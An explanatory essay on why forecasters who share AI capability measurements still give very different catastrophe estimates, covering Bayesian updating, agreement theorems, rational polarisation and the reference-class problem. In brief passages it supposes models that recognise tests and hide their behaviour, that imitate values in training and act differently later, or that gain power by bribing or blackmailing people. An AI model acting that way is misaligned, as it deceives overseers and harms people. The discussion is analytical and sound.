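# Why experts who share AI capability measurements still disagree about AI risk

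## What capability tests measure and what risk estimates claim

A *capability measurement* is a test result that describes what an AI system can do under stated conditions. A *risk estimate* is the probability or expected size that a forecaster assigns to a defined serious harm from AI within a defined period. AI companies' safety policies rely heavily on capability measurements, but experts who accept the same measurements can give risk estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100.

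In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven people who were sceptical about AI risk and eleven who were concerned about it. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned participants. But the sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by the same date was 0.12%, while the concerned group's was 20%, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

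### Probabilities and the people who give them

A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4 for the event, and a probability of 0.12% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 830. The two estimates are about 20 percentage points apart, but the larger is about 167 times the smaller. Any statement that two groups are "far apart" or "moving closer" therefore needs to specify the measure, such as percentage points or ratios.

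Researchers usually summarise a group's forecasts by the median, the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. Suppose five forecasters give 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is 1%, while the average is about 12% because one high answer pulls it up. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers, here from 0.5% to 10%, and shows how much the forecasters disagree.

Disagreement between people differs from uncertainty within one person's forecast, and published figures make the two easy to confuse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey in which the median expert gave an 80% probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100. The survey defined AGI as an affordable system better than most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming that AGI does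 arrive, experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. The 26 years between the first and last dates reflect the uncertainty within a typical forecast, and the range would be just as wide if every expert had given identical answers.

Domain experts, who work on the subject itself, are one of the three main groups who answer such surveys. The institute's regular panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The concerned experts of 2023 were referred by members of the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, so we can't infer from their 20% figure what AI researchers in general believe.

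Superforecasters are generalists who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments, and they don't need special knowledge of AI to qualify. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The tournament questions resolved fairly soon, and nobody can yet check superforecasters' accuracy on questions about 2100. Surveys of the general public provide a third comparison.

### How researchers measure capabilities

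The most familiar measurement is the benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. When scores are this close to 100%, the benchmark can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness and 99.9% with another setup, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Two experts can therefore cite different ARC-AGI-3 scores for the same model and both be correct. Whichever harness is used, a benchmark score leaves out who would use the model, against what target, and how harm would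 follow.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks instead. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, which relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

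where p is the agent's probability of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, h, is the 50% time horizon: when t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8, and it is always shorter. With b = 1 it is a quarter of h. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and says nothing about how long the agent can work alone. In fact agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

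In May 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. By then METR was running short of hard tasks. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using an extended set of tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, on this set, GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new set are mostly estimates.

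The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon measured for any single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. When METR revised its task set in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of the older GPT-4. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also don't represent equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI systems than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

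The time horizon mostly leaves out messy tasks and tasks that depend on context. The tasks it includes come largely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear success criteria, and suit a newcomer who doesn't know the project's history. The November update added some work that calls for judgment, and models did less well on it. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, and the staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, the newest models had moved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

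A controlled uplift trial measures how much an AI system increases people's chance of completing a task, an increase called *uplift*. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the system and compare the two groups' success rates. In a wet-laboratory trial published in February 2026, novices with language models completed a virology workflow no more often than novices with only the internet. Of the main kinds of test, this one bears most directly on misuse, but it is slow. The February trial used models from mid-2025, and newer models had overtaken them before the results came out. Its volunteers were also beginners following a set programme. A determined group with some training might gain more from the same help, or might not need it.

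### What a risk estimate has to specify

Forecasters can't assign a probability to "the risk from AI" until they define the harm, the threshold at which it counts, the period, and any conditions on the forecast. These definitions vary widely. The 2026 survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) included one question about an event that kills at least 50 people and another about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. At today's population, the second threshold is over 800 million deaths, about 16 million times the first.

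| Study | Harm and threshold | Period | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | An AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Before the end of 2050 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 |
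| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023 | Extinction or collapse of civilisation because of AI | By 2100 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023 | Extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported well-being because of AI | The next 1,000 years | None |

A risk estimate can depend more on the outcome being forecast than on the expert making the forecast. In 2026 the median expert gave the 50-death event a 62% chance of happening by 2050. The median estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year was 5% if AI progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow.

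Those last two figures are *conditional forecasts*, probabilities that assume a particular scenario happens. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers; in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. Two forecasters can agree on both figures and still disagree about the total risk, because they differ on how likely each scenario is. If these were the only two scenarios, someone who gave the rapid one an 80% chance would put the total risk at 4.2%, and someone who gave it 20% would put it at 1.8%.

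It is harder to specify which catastrophes count as AI-related. Some of the institute's forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. A pandemic or war in which AI played some part could be counted either way, so forecasters who expect the same events may still report different probabilities of an "AI-related" catastrophe.

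### From a test score to a harm

A capability measured by a test leads to harm only if several other conditions are met. The capability has to carry over to the real world. Someone then has to use it to do damage, or the system itself has to behave in a damaging way. That use or behavior has to cause harm on the scale in question, and society has to fail to prevent or contain it.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities but not for risk. Their alternative, developed on cyberattacks, multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. With invented numbers, 200 groups that each make five attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $1 million of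 damage per success, cause an expected $20 million of damage a year. If AI raises the chance of success to 3%, the total becomes $30 million. If AI also draws in another 200 such groups, the total doubles to $60 million. A hacking benchmark helps most with estimating the chance of success and little with predicting the number of new attackers, which depends on how people behave.

Even the first link, from test to real-world ability, is weak. The *inference gap* is the distance between what a test measures and the real-world step it is supposed to inform. Some figures for it appeared late in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how agents perform on the company's own research work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help and 79% of checks on training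 runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of finished models).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data of this kind from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact multiples are somewhat uncertain because Naam used a composite index of benchmarks rather than METR's direct readings. But even if the gap were a tenth that size, experts could easily accept the same score and disagree about what it implies.

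Modest differences at each later step are enough to produce the gap of 2023. Suppose two forecasters both give powerful AI a 90% chance, and four further steps must each go badly for a catastrophe to follow. One gives every step a 70% chance, given the steps before it, and gets a total of about 22%. The other gives every step 20% and gets about 0.14%. They differ by no more than a factor of 3.5 at any single step, but their totals differ by a factor of 150. These numbers are only an illustration, and how to set up the chain of steps is also open to dispute. The concerned participants in 2023 said instead that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, and that some of them seem unlikely. Multiplying the probabilities in that chain gives a small chance of survival.

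People who agree on a score can differ in their *priors*, the probabilities they gave to a claim before they saw the evidence. They can also differ in their *base rates*, the frequencies of an event in a chosen set of past cases. The sceptics of 2023 relied on how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned participants relied on the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Finally, they can differ in their *causal models of harm*, their accounts of the steps from capability to harm, with a probability or size for each step. A test result that removes the last serious obstacle in one expert's model may leave most of the obstacles in another's.

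## When shared evidence should bring agreement and when it should not

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a probability should change when new evidence arrives. In its odds form it reads

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The odds before the evidence come from the forecaster's prior. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster thinks a model has a 60% chance of passing a test if AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and a 20% chance if it won't. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so the forecaster should triple their odds of catastrophe.

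### How one result moves two forecasters

Forecaster A starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and forecaster B starts at 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. Both give the test result a likelihood ratio of 3. A's odds rise to 3 to 9, or 25%, and B's rise to 3 to 999, or about 0.30%. Although they agree on how strong the evidence is, the gap between them grows from 9.9 percentage points to 24.7.

The gap in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) hasn't changed. Multiplying the odds by 3 adds the logarithm of 3 to the log-odds, so both forecasters have moved by the same amount. If more results of the same strength come in, the gap in percentage points keeps growing for a while and then shrinks toward zero, while the gap in log-odds stays the same.

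| Results with a likelihood ratio of 3 | A | B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.3% | 24.7 |
| 4 | 90% | 7.5% | 82.5 |
| 6 | 98.8% | 42.2% | 56.6 |
| 9 | 99.95% | 95.2% | 4.8 |

The table applies only if each result adds new information. Nine benchmarks that measure much the same skill would provide far less evidence than nine independent ones.

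B may also read the result differently. If B thinks a capable model would pass with probability 60% in a world heading for catastrophe and 50% in a world that isn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. B then moves from 0.1% to 0.12%, while A moves to 25%. A's estimate was 100 times B's and is now about 208 times B's, and the gap has also widened in log-odds. Both forecasters accept the test and calculate correctly, but B considers a strong score weak evidence of catastrophe because B expects strong AI in most futures, including the safe ones.

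### Two theorems about agreement

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people share a prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because each person must know the other's probability, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

The proof depends on the shared prior. A would report the same probability, q, in every situation that remains possible given what is common knowledge between A and B. The prior probability of the event, given that set of situations, is an average of values that all equal q, so it is q. By the same reasoning, it also equals B's reported probability, r. Since A and B share one prior, q and r must be equal. If they had different priors, the argument would produce two averages, which might not be equal.

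Suppose A and B both start by giving a claim a 50% probability. A privately sees a result with a likelihood ratio of 3 and moves to 75%, while B privately sees one with a likelihood ratio of one third and moves to 25%. When they exchange estimates, each can work out the likelihood ratio of the other's result. The two results cancel, and both return to 50%. But if B had said 25% because B's prior was 25%, A would not have learned of any new evidence from B's estimate.

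Experts on AI risk are closer to this last case, since they mostly read the same published tests but start from different priors. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two people with different priors who watch the same endless stream of observations. They showed that if neither person gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, their forecasts of the entire future will merge with probability 1.

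QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, describes two people watching repeated flips of a coin. The sceptic initially expects heads 11% of the time and the optimist 89%. After 600 flips, their probabilities for the next flip differ by about one percentage point, whatever the flips were. Agreement about the whole future takes longer. The theorem measures it by the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event. In simulations that drew the coin's bias from the sceptic's prior, this difference still averaged 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000. It fell most slowly for coins that almost never landed heads, because the optimist had initially given such coins very little weight.

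The ban on zero probabilities is essential. If one person is certain that the coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other is certain that it's 75%, no number of flips will change either estimate. Few forecasters claim certainty about AI, so this probably isn't the main obstacle to agreement. A bigger problem is that the theorem puts no limit on how long agreement can take. Nobody can watch thousands of centuries to see how many contain an AI catastrophe, and two forecasters' estimates for 2100 might not converge until 2100.

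Agreement also needn't grow steadily. In a QuantEcon example with two observations, the distance between two people's beliefs starts at 0.20. The first observation raises the expected distance to 0.23 under one person's beliefs and 0.30 under the other's, and the second reduces it to zero. So a gap that widens after one round of evidence doesn't prove that anyone is reasoning badly.

### When people are unsure how to read the evidence

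Blackwell and Dubins's theorem concerns forecasts of future observations. Test scores are observations, but experts want to know how dangerous AI is, and scores are only indirect evidence of that. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) showed in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that this difference can be enough to prevent agreement.

In the textbook version of their model, two people see a long series of public signals about a claim and know how reliable the signals are. For example, they might know that 70% will be favourable if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. They can then tell from the long-run share of favourable signals whether the claim is true, whatever they believed at first.

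A little doubt about the accuracy of the signals can prevent agreement. Suppose A gives the claim a probability of two thirds and is 99% sure that the signals are right very close to 70% of the time. B gives the claim one third and is 99% sure that they are right very close to 75% of the time. Both allow a 1% chance that the signals carry no information. Over a very long series, 70% of the signals turn out to be favourable, and A becomes almost certain that the claim is true. But B expected about 75% if the claim was true and 25% if it was false, and the series is too long for luck to explain the difference. B therefore concludes that the signals carry no information and goes back to one third. The gap between them has doubled, from 33 percentage points to 67. Any other long-run share would also leave a gap of either 33 or 67 points.

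Before the signals arrive, each person is about 99% sure of learning the truth and about equally sure that the other will not. Afterwards they agree that about 70% of future signals will be favourable. Similarly, two AI experts could make identical predictions about the next model's benchmark scores and still draw different conclusions about catastrophe.

Doubting the signals can be sensible. Acemoglu and colleagues consider inspectors who look for nuclear residue in a country suspected of having a secret weapons programme. Residue at three sites would be close to proof. But if the inspectors found residue everywhere, they would start to suspect their instruments. Similarly, a forecaster who had trusted AI benchmarks could start to doubt them after seeing near-perfect scores on every one available.

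The theorem shows that for any textbook model, some tiny amount of doubt destroys long-run agreement, but not every small doubt does, because the shape of the doubt matters. In the main example, agreement breaks down when the doubt has thick tails, meaning that large departures from the expected reliability remain fairly plausible, but survives when the tails are thin, as in a normal distribution. Even when agreement eventually breaks down, people's beliefs can stay close together for a long time first.

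The same evidence can also move two people's estimates in opposite directions. This can't happen if they agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, because they then have the same likelihood ratio, which raises both estimates or lowers both. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that it can happen when people hold different beliefs about a third factor that affects the evidence. In one example, two people glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is stronger.

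Their medical example can be worked through with invented numbers. Two doctors agree that a patient has either Disease 1 or Disease 2, and that the chance of high cholesterol is 90% if the patient has Disease 1 with low blood sugar or Disease 2 with high blood sugar, and 10% otherwise. Doctor A puts the probability of Disease 1 at 60% and of low blood sugar at 80%. Doctor B puts them at 40% and 20%. The test shows high cholesterol. For A, the likelihood ratio in favour of Disease 1 is 0.74 to 0.26, or about 2.8, so A's estimate of Disease 1 rises to 81%. B's ratio is the inverse, so B's estimate falls to 19%. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 62, even though they agree completely about how the diseases produce test results.

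AI safety tests could split experts in a similar way. Suppose a model behaves perfectly throughout a test, and the third factor is whether it can recognise that it is being tested. Experts who think it can't will find the result reassuring, while those who think it probably can may learn little from the good behaviour, or may even see it as a sign that the model is hiding how it would otherwise behave.

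Polarisation of this kind may be fairly common among rational people. *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2009) used simulations and found that it occurred relatively often in the class of models considered. A 2014 paper by Jern and colleagues also reinterprets a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies and both became more confident in their views. Psychologists had taken this as a clear case of bias. Jern and colleagues show that it could be rational if readers believe that researchers tend to get results that match their own views, and that most researchers disagree with the reader. But showing that the response could be rational isn't evidence that the participants reasoned this way.

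### What forecasters should expect from the next test

Rational polarisation is predictable only within limits. A Bayesian forecaster's current estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold later. Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* calls this the martingale property. If A is at 20% today and confidently expects to be at 30% after next month's test, A should already be higher than 20%. For this reason, Dorst's *Rational Polarization* argues that standard Bayesian assumptions make predictable polarisation irrational, whatever people's background beliefs are. A result may push two people apart, but neither can expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average.

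This property also limits how much agreement two forecasters can expect from a test. Let A's estimate be a and B's be b, with a above b. A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's risk estimate, and here both forecasters give the answer "yes" the same probability, p. Their current estimates are then averages of their conditional forecasts:

a = p × a(yes) + (1 − p) × a(no)

b = p × b(yes) + (1 − p) × b(no)

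Subtracting the second line from the first shows that today's gap, a − b, is the average of the two future gaps if A stays above B after either answer. If one answer would put B above A, that future gap is negative in the subtraction, but its actual size is positive, so the average size of the future gaps is larger than today's gap. The expected gap in percentage points is therefore at least as large as the current one.

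For example, suppose expert A puts the risk at 20% and would move to 30% if the answer to a question were yes and 10% if it were no. Expert B puts the risk at 1% and would move to 2% or 0%. Both think yes and no are equally likely. The gap between them would be 28 points after a yes and 10 after a no, which averages to 19, the same as today. The question matters a great deal to A, and the answer may well bring the two closer, but neither expert can expect it to narrow the gap on average.

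The result holds only for percentage points. Suppose that B stays at 1% whatever happens, while A moves from 20% to either 38% or 2% with equal probability. The gap averages 19 percentage points, the same as today. In log-odds, using natural logarithms, it averages 2.4, compared with 3.2 today. A study may therefore find expected convergence on one scale and none on the other.

Forecasters can expect the gap between them to shrink in percentage points when they disagree about the answer to the crux. This time A gives "yes" an 80% chance and would end at 22.5% after a yes or 10% after a no. B gives "yes" a 20% chance and would end at 4.2% or 0.2%. Weighted by these chances, the forecasts still average 20% for A and 1% for B, but the gap falls from 19 points to 18.3 after a yes or 9.8 after a no. Either answer moves the forecaster who thought it unlikely further than the other. A yes raises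 B by 3.2 points and A by 2.5, while a no lowers A by 10 points and B by 0.8.

Both forecasters can anticipate this. A expects a gap of 16.6 points, and B expects 11.5. The reduction A expects is the difference between their probabilities for the crux multiplied by how far the answer would swing B's estimate, or 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points. The reduction B expects depends instead on the swing in A's estimate, and is 0.6 × 12.5 = 7.5 points. A crux is therefore useful only if the forecasters disagree about the answer and the answer matters to at least one of their estimates. The direction of the disagreement also matters. If A thought "yes" unlikely and B expected it, both would expect the answer to widen the gap.

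This helps explain why impressive capability results can leave the dispute about AI risk largely unchanged. The sceptical and concerned forecasters of 2023 gave almost the same probability to very powerful AI by 2100, so its arrival by then would surprise neither group. It is harder to find questions on which the two sides make different predictions, and the main purpose of an adversarial collaboration is to look for them.

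The averaging rule holds for each person's forecasts, but a group's median conditional forecasts may not average to its median overall forecast. The gap between two groups' medians can therefore appear to shrink or grow in expectation even if every member of both groups is consistent.

### Whether another expert's dissent is evidence

In the crux example, A treated B's estimate as a fixed fact and waited for news about AI. A could also treat the estimate as evidence. If B has read the same material and is just as careful, B's low number may indicate that A has made a mistake. Philosophers have argued at length about how far A should move toward B's estimate for this reason alone.

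In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the *equal weight view*, which holds that when you learn a peer disagrees with you, you should think yourself no more likely to be right than the peer. Elga defines a peer as someone you consider just as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagree, setting aside your own reasoning about the disputed question. David Christensen has defended a similar position.

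In his main argument, Elga imagines two friends of equal ability who judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the official results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time they disagree. After many disagreements, that friend would be almost certain of having the better record, and so of being the better judge. But the friend has learned nothing except that they often disagree. Elga concludes that 70% confidence was unreasonable from the start.

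Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view discards the evidence the peers began with. In one of Kelly's cases, two people study the same evidence, which supports giving a hypothesis a probability of 20%. One gives it 20%, while the other misjudges the evidence and gives it 80%. The equal weight view moves both to 50%, and would do so whatever the evidence supported. In another case, the evidence supports 30%, but one peer says 70% and the other says 90%. They split the difference and settle on 80%. The equal weight view would now count 80% as the reasonable estimate, though neither peer had a good reason for a high number before they met.

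Defenders might answer that splitting the difference is necessary for a reasonable estimate but not sufficient, so the two people at 80% are still unreasonable. Kelly objects that when the pair who began at 20% and 80% both arrive at 50%, they have the same evidence and the same estimate, yet only one would count as reasonable.

Kelly thinks people should take their peers' opinions into account. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should still become less confident if one colleague after another independently examines it and declares it unsound. Kelly calls their verdicts higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has judged the original evidence. On Kelly's *total evidence view*, a reasonable estimate depends on both the original evidence and the peers' opinions, and their relative weight varies from case to case. So Elga, Christensen and Kelly all accept that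 a peer's dissent is normally some reason to change an estimate, but they disagree about how much someone who has judged the evidence correctly needs to change theirs.

The best reply on behalf of equal weight is that people can't directly see who judged the evidence correctly, since both sides in a dispute will believe that they did. Christensen therefore wants people to assess a dissenter's reliability on grounds that are independent of the disputed reasoning. Otherwise, anyone could dismiss any critic for having reached the wrong answer. Kelly's best reply is that good reasoning still supports its conclusion even if bad reasoning can feel the same from the inside. A valid proof remains very strong evidence, and one colleague's failure to appreciate it shouldn't cancel it out. Kelly's position seems more plausible about what the evidence supports, but it is hard to use when the question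 is which side has misread the evidence. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (Weatherson 2013) raises a different difficulty for equal weight. Many philosophers reject the view, so anyone who follows it seems obliged to become less confident in it.

Even if the equal weight view is correct, experts on AI risk may not have to move much toward each other's opinions. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about many connected moral questions. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as she is on abortion and doesn't have to give Beth's opinion equal weight. Experts on AI risk are often in Ann's position. They disagree about how quickly societies change, how hard advanced AI would be to control and how well institutions would respond, and each side can cite the other's answers as a reason to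 doubt the other's judgment. A forecasting record is a more independent test, but superforecasters' records cover only short-range questions.

Even if the two sides accepted each other as peers, they would still have to decide how to split the difference. The simple average of the 2023 medians, 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics, is about 10%, while the midpoint in log-odds is about 1.7%. Adopting the average would make the sceptics' estimate more than 80 times higher, and adopting the log-odds midpoint would cut the concerned group's estimate by more than 90%. Kelly's examples use the simple average, but Elga says the equal weight view doesn't in general require it.

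Kelly points out that agreement among many people is strong evidence only if they reached their views independently. The philosopher G.A. Cohen noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction about language that those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected. He didn't think this was an accident, so the number of philosophers on each side was weaker evidence than it seemed. Agreement among AI experts may also be weaker evidence when they learned the subject from the same colleagues and essays.

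The underlying question is whether one body of evidence can support more than one reasonable estimate. Kelly argues that the equal weight view holds only if it cannot. If two people can reasonably hold slightly different probabilities on the same evidence, and both know it, then neither has an error to correct when they meet. In Bayesian terms, a single correct estimate for every body of evidence would require a single correct prior. Kelly doubts that there is one, and notes that even Bayesians who place strict limits on priors rarely go so far. But even if priors can reasonably vary, not every prior is acceptable, so whether 0.12% and 20% could both be reasonable depends on how the forecasters arrived at their priors.

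## Prior beliefs and base rates

Many of the reasons the sceptical and concerned forecasters of 2023 had for their priors weren't about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report on that project by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, says that the sceptics thought rapid extinction unlikely because the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants expected far more capable AI to endanger humans by default, as humans had endangered less intelligent species.

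Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But the sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned participants thought it extraordinary to claim that humans would survive alongside machines smarter than themselves.

Attitudes like these may extend beyond AI. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, said that forecasters' beliefs about different risks were correlated in an earlier tournament. He said one possible explanation is a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is.

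### The world usually changes slowly

The sceptics' main evidence was the history of technology, in which new inventions take years to reach most users and old ones often stay in use longer than predicted. The median sceptic gave a 2% probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, compared with 43% in the concerned group, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than anyone in the concerned group. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding also cites trends in computer hardware and economic growth as reasons to doubt sudden change.

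Extinction would also be hard to bring about. The review *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate almost all humans, in every environment they inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time.

Critics answer that AI is developing unusually fast. The tasks that leading models can manage are quickly getting longer, and some concerned participants expected AI to speed up AI research itself. A sceptic can accept this and still expect factories, laws and armies to change as slowly as before. The remaining disagreement is about whether AI could do great harm while institutions stay slow. Some concerned participants thought it could, because an AI system could act through computer networks or by bribing and blackmailing people.

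Slow change is also less reassuring than it seems. Vinding thinks AI could come to dominate the future over many decades or even centuries, with very large consequences. If so, slow change makes a catastrophe by 2100 less likely, but doesn't necessarily make it less likely that one eventually happens. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* criticises the less considered optimism of machine learning researchers who assume that everything will go well by default and wait for overwhelming evidence before changing course. That criticism is fair when people have never examined their prior, but it doesn't show that the prior is wrong.

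### More intelligent species have displaced others

One concerned participant argued that if people build AI significantly more capable than themselves, the AI's aims will shape the planet, much as humans rather than other mammals shape most of the Earth's surface today. The AI wouldn't need to be hostile, since human extinction could be a side effect of its use of land, energy and materials. The concerned group's analogy has a historical basis, because many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

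However, many less intelligent species have survived, and some thrive close to people. One sceptic asked who would ever try to hunt down every last cockroach. One of the concerned participants lowered their estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe during the project after learning more about how often other species went extinct after humans arose. The extinctions are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Humans caused all of them, so they amount to one case of a more intelligent species spreading across the world rather than hundreds of independent cases.

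Another common objection, listed in *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, is that power doesn't generally come from intelligence. Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, imagines that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would be no faster, and they would have the same machines and energy supply. This example counts mainly against a sudden takeover, because people with an IQ of 200 would presumably build better cars before long. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* identifies gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would gradually gain control by acquiring power and resources, but allows that someone may be able to fill them.

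AI also differs from an invading species because people design it, train it and decide where to use it. One sceptic expected AI systems to learn human values from human data. A concerned participant replied that a system could imitate human behaviour during training without having the internal processes that produce it in people, and then behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

The analogy is better evidence that humans could lose control of their future than that they would all die. Most of the species that survived the spread of humans have no say in what people do to their habitats. One concerned participant made a similar distinction and moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover".

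### How far to trust a theoretical argument

The sceptics doubted that multi-step logical arguments help much with forecasting. One said that theories usually fail when tested against reality, unless they have a firm basis in something like mathematics. Another participant, asked to summarise the sceptics' best points, wrote that long arguments without direct evidence, built on vague concepts such as "intelligence", have often been wrong. Some people who take the risk seriously have similar doubts. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* describes a researcher who supports the growth of AI safety work but thinks its classic arguments have had too little scrutiny, given how much money and how many careers depend on them.

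The concerned participants replied that their argument isn't especially long. One said that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, seem to be making progress, and don't know how to control what it would want. Another used "default-success" for reasoning that multiplies the probabilities of the steps to extinction, and "default-failure" for reasoning that does the same for the steps to survival. Both rely on chains of steps, so a general distrust of long chains isn't a reason to choose one over the other.

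A forecaster who distrusts an argument can still give it some weight. For example, an argument might imply a 60% chance of catastrophe if it is sound, while the forecaster would otherwise say 0.1%. If the forecaster thinks the argument has a one-in-three chance of being sound, their overall estimate is about 20%, the concerned group's median. A one-in-a-hundred chance gives 0.7%. To reach the sceptics' 0.12%, the forecaster has to put the chance at about 1 in 3,000.

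Sceptics can reply that history is full of alarming arguments, and that giving a hundred of them a 1% chance each means expecting one to be sound. They can also deny that this argument, even if sound, implies a chance close to 60% by 2100. These replies justify discounting the argument heavily, but probably not by 3,000 to 1 when many informed people accept it.

### Which past cases count

A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Every event belongs to many sets, and may be common in one and rare in another. The data alone don't determine which set to use, which is the reference class problem. The 2023 participants mentioned the Industrial Revolution, the extinctions that followed the spread of humans, the effect of earlier technologies on economic growth, and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Industrial accidents and weapons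 are other obvious candidates.

| Reference class | What it suggests about AI | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Past technologies | Large effects spread over decades, without extinction | No earlier technology could do research or make plans |
| Extinctions after humans arrived | Less capable species lose control of their future, and some die out | Humans evolved, whereas people design AI |
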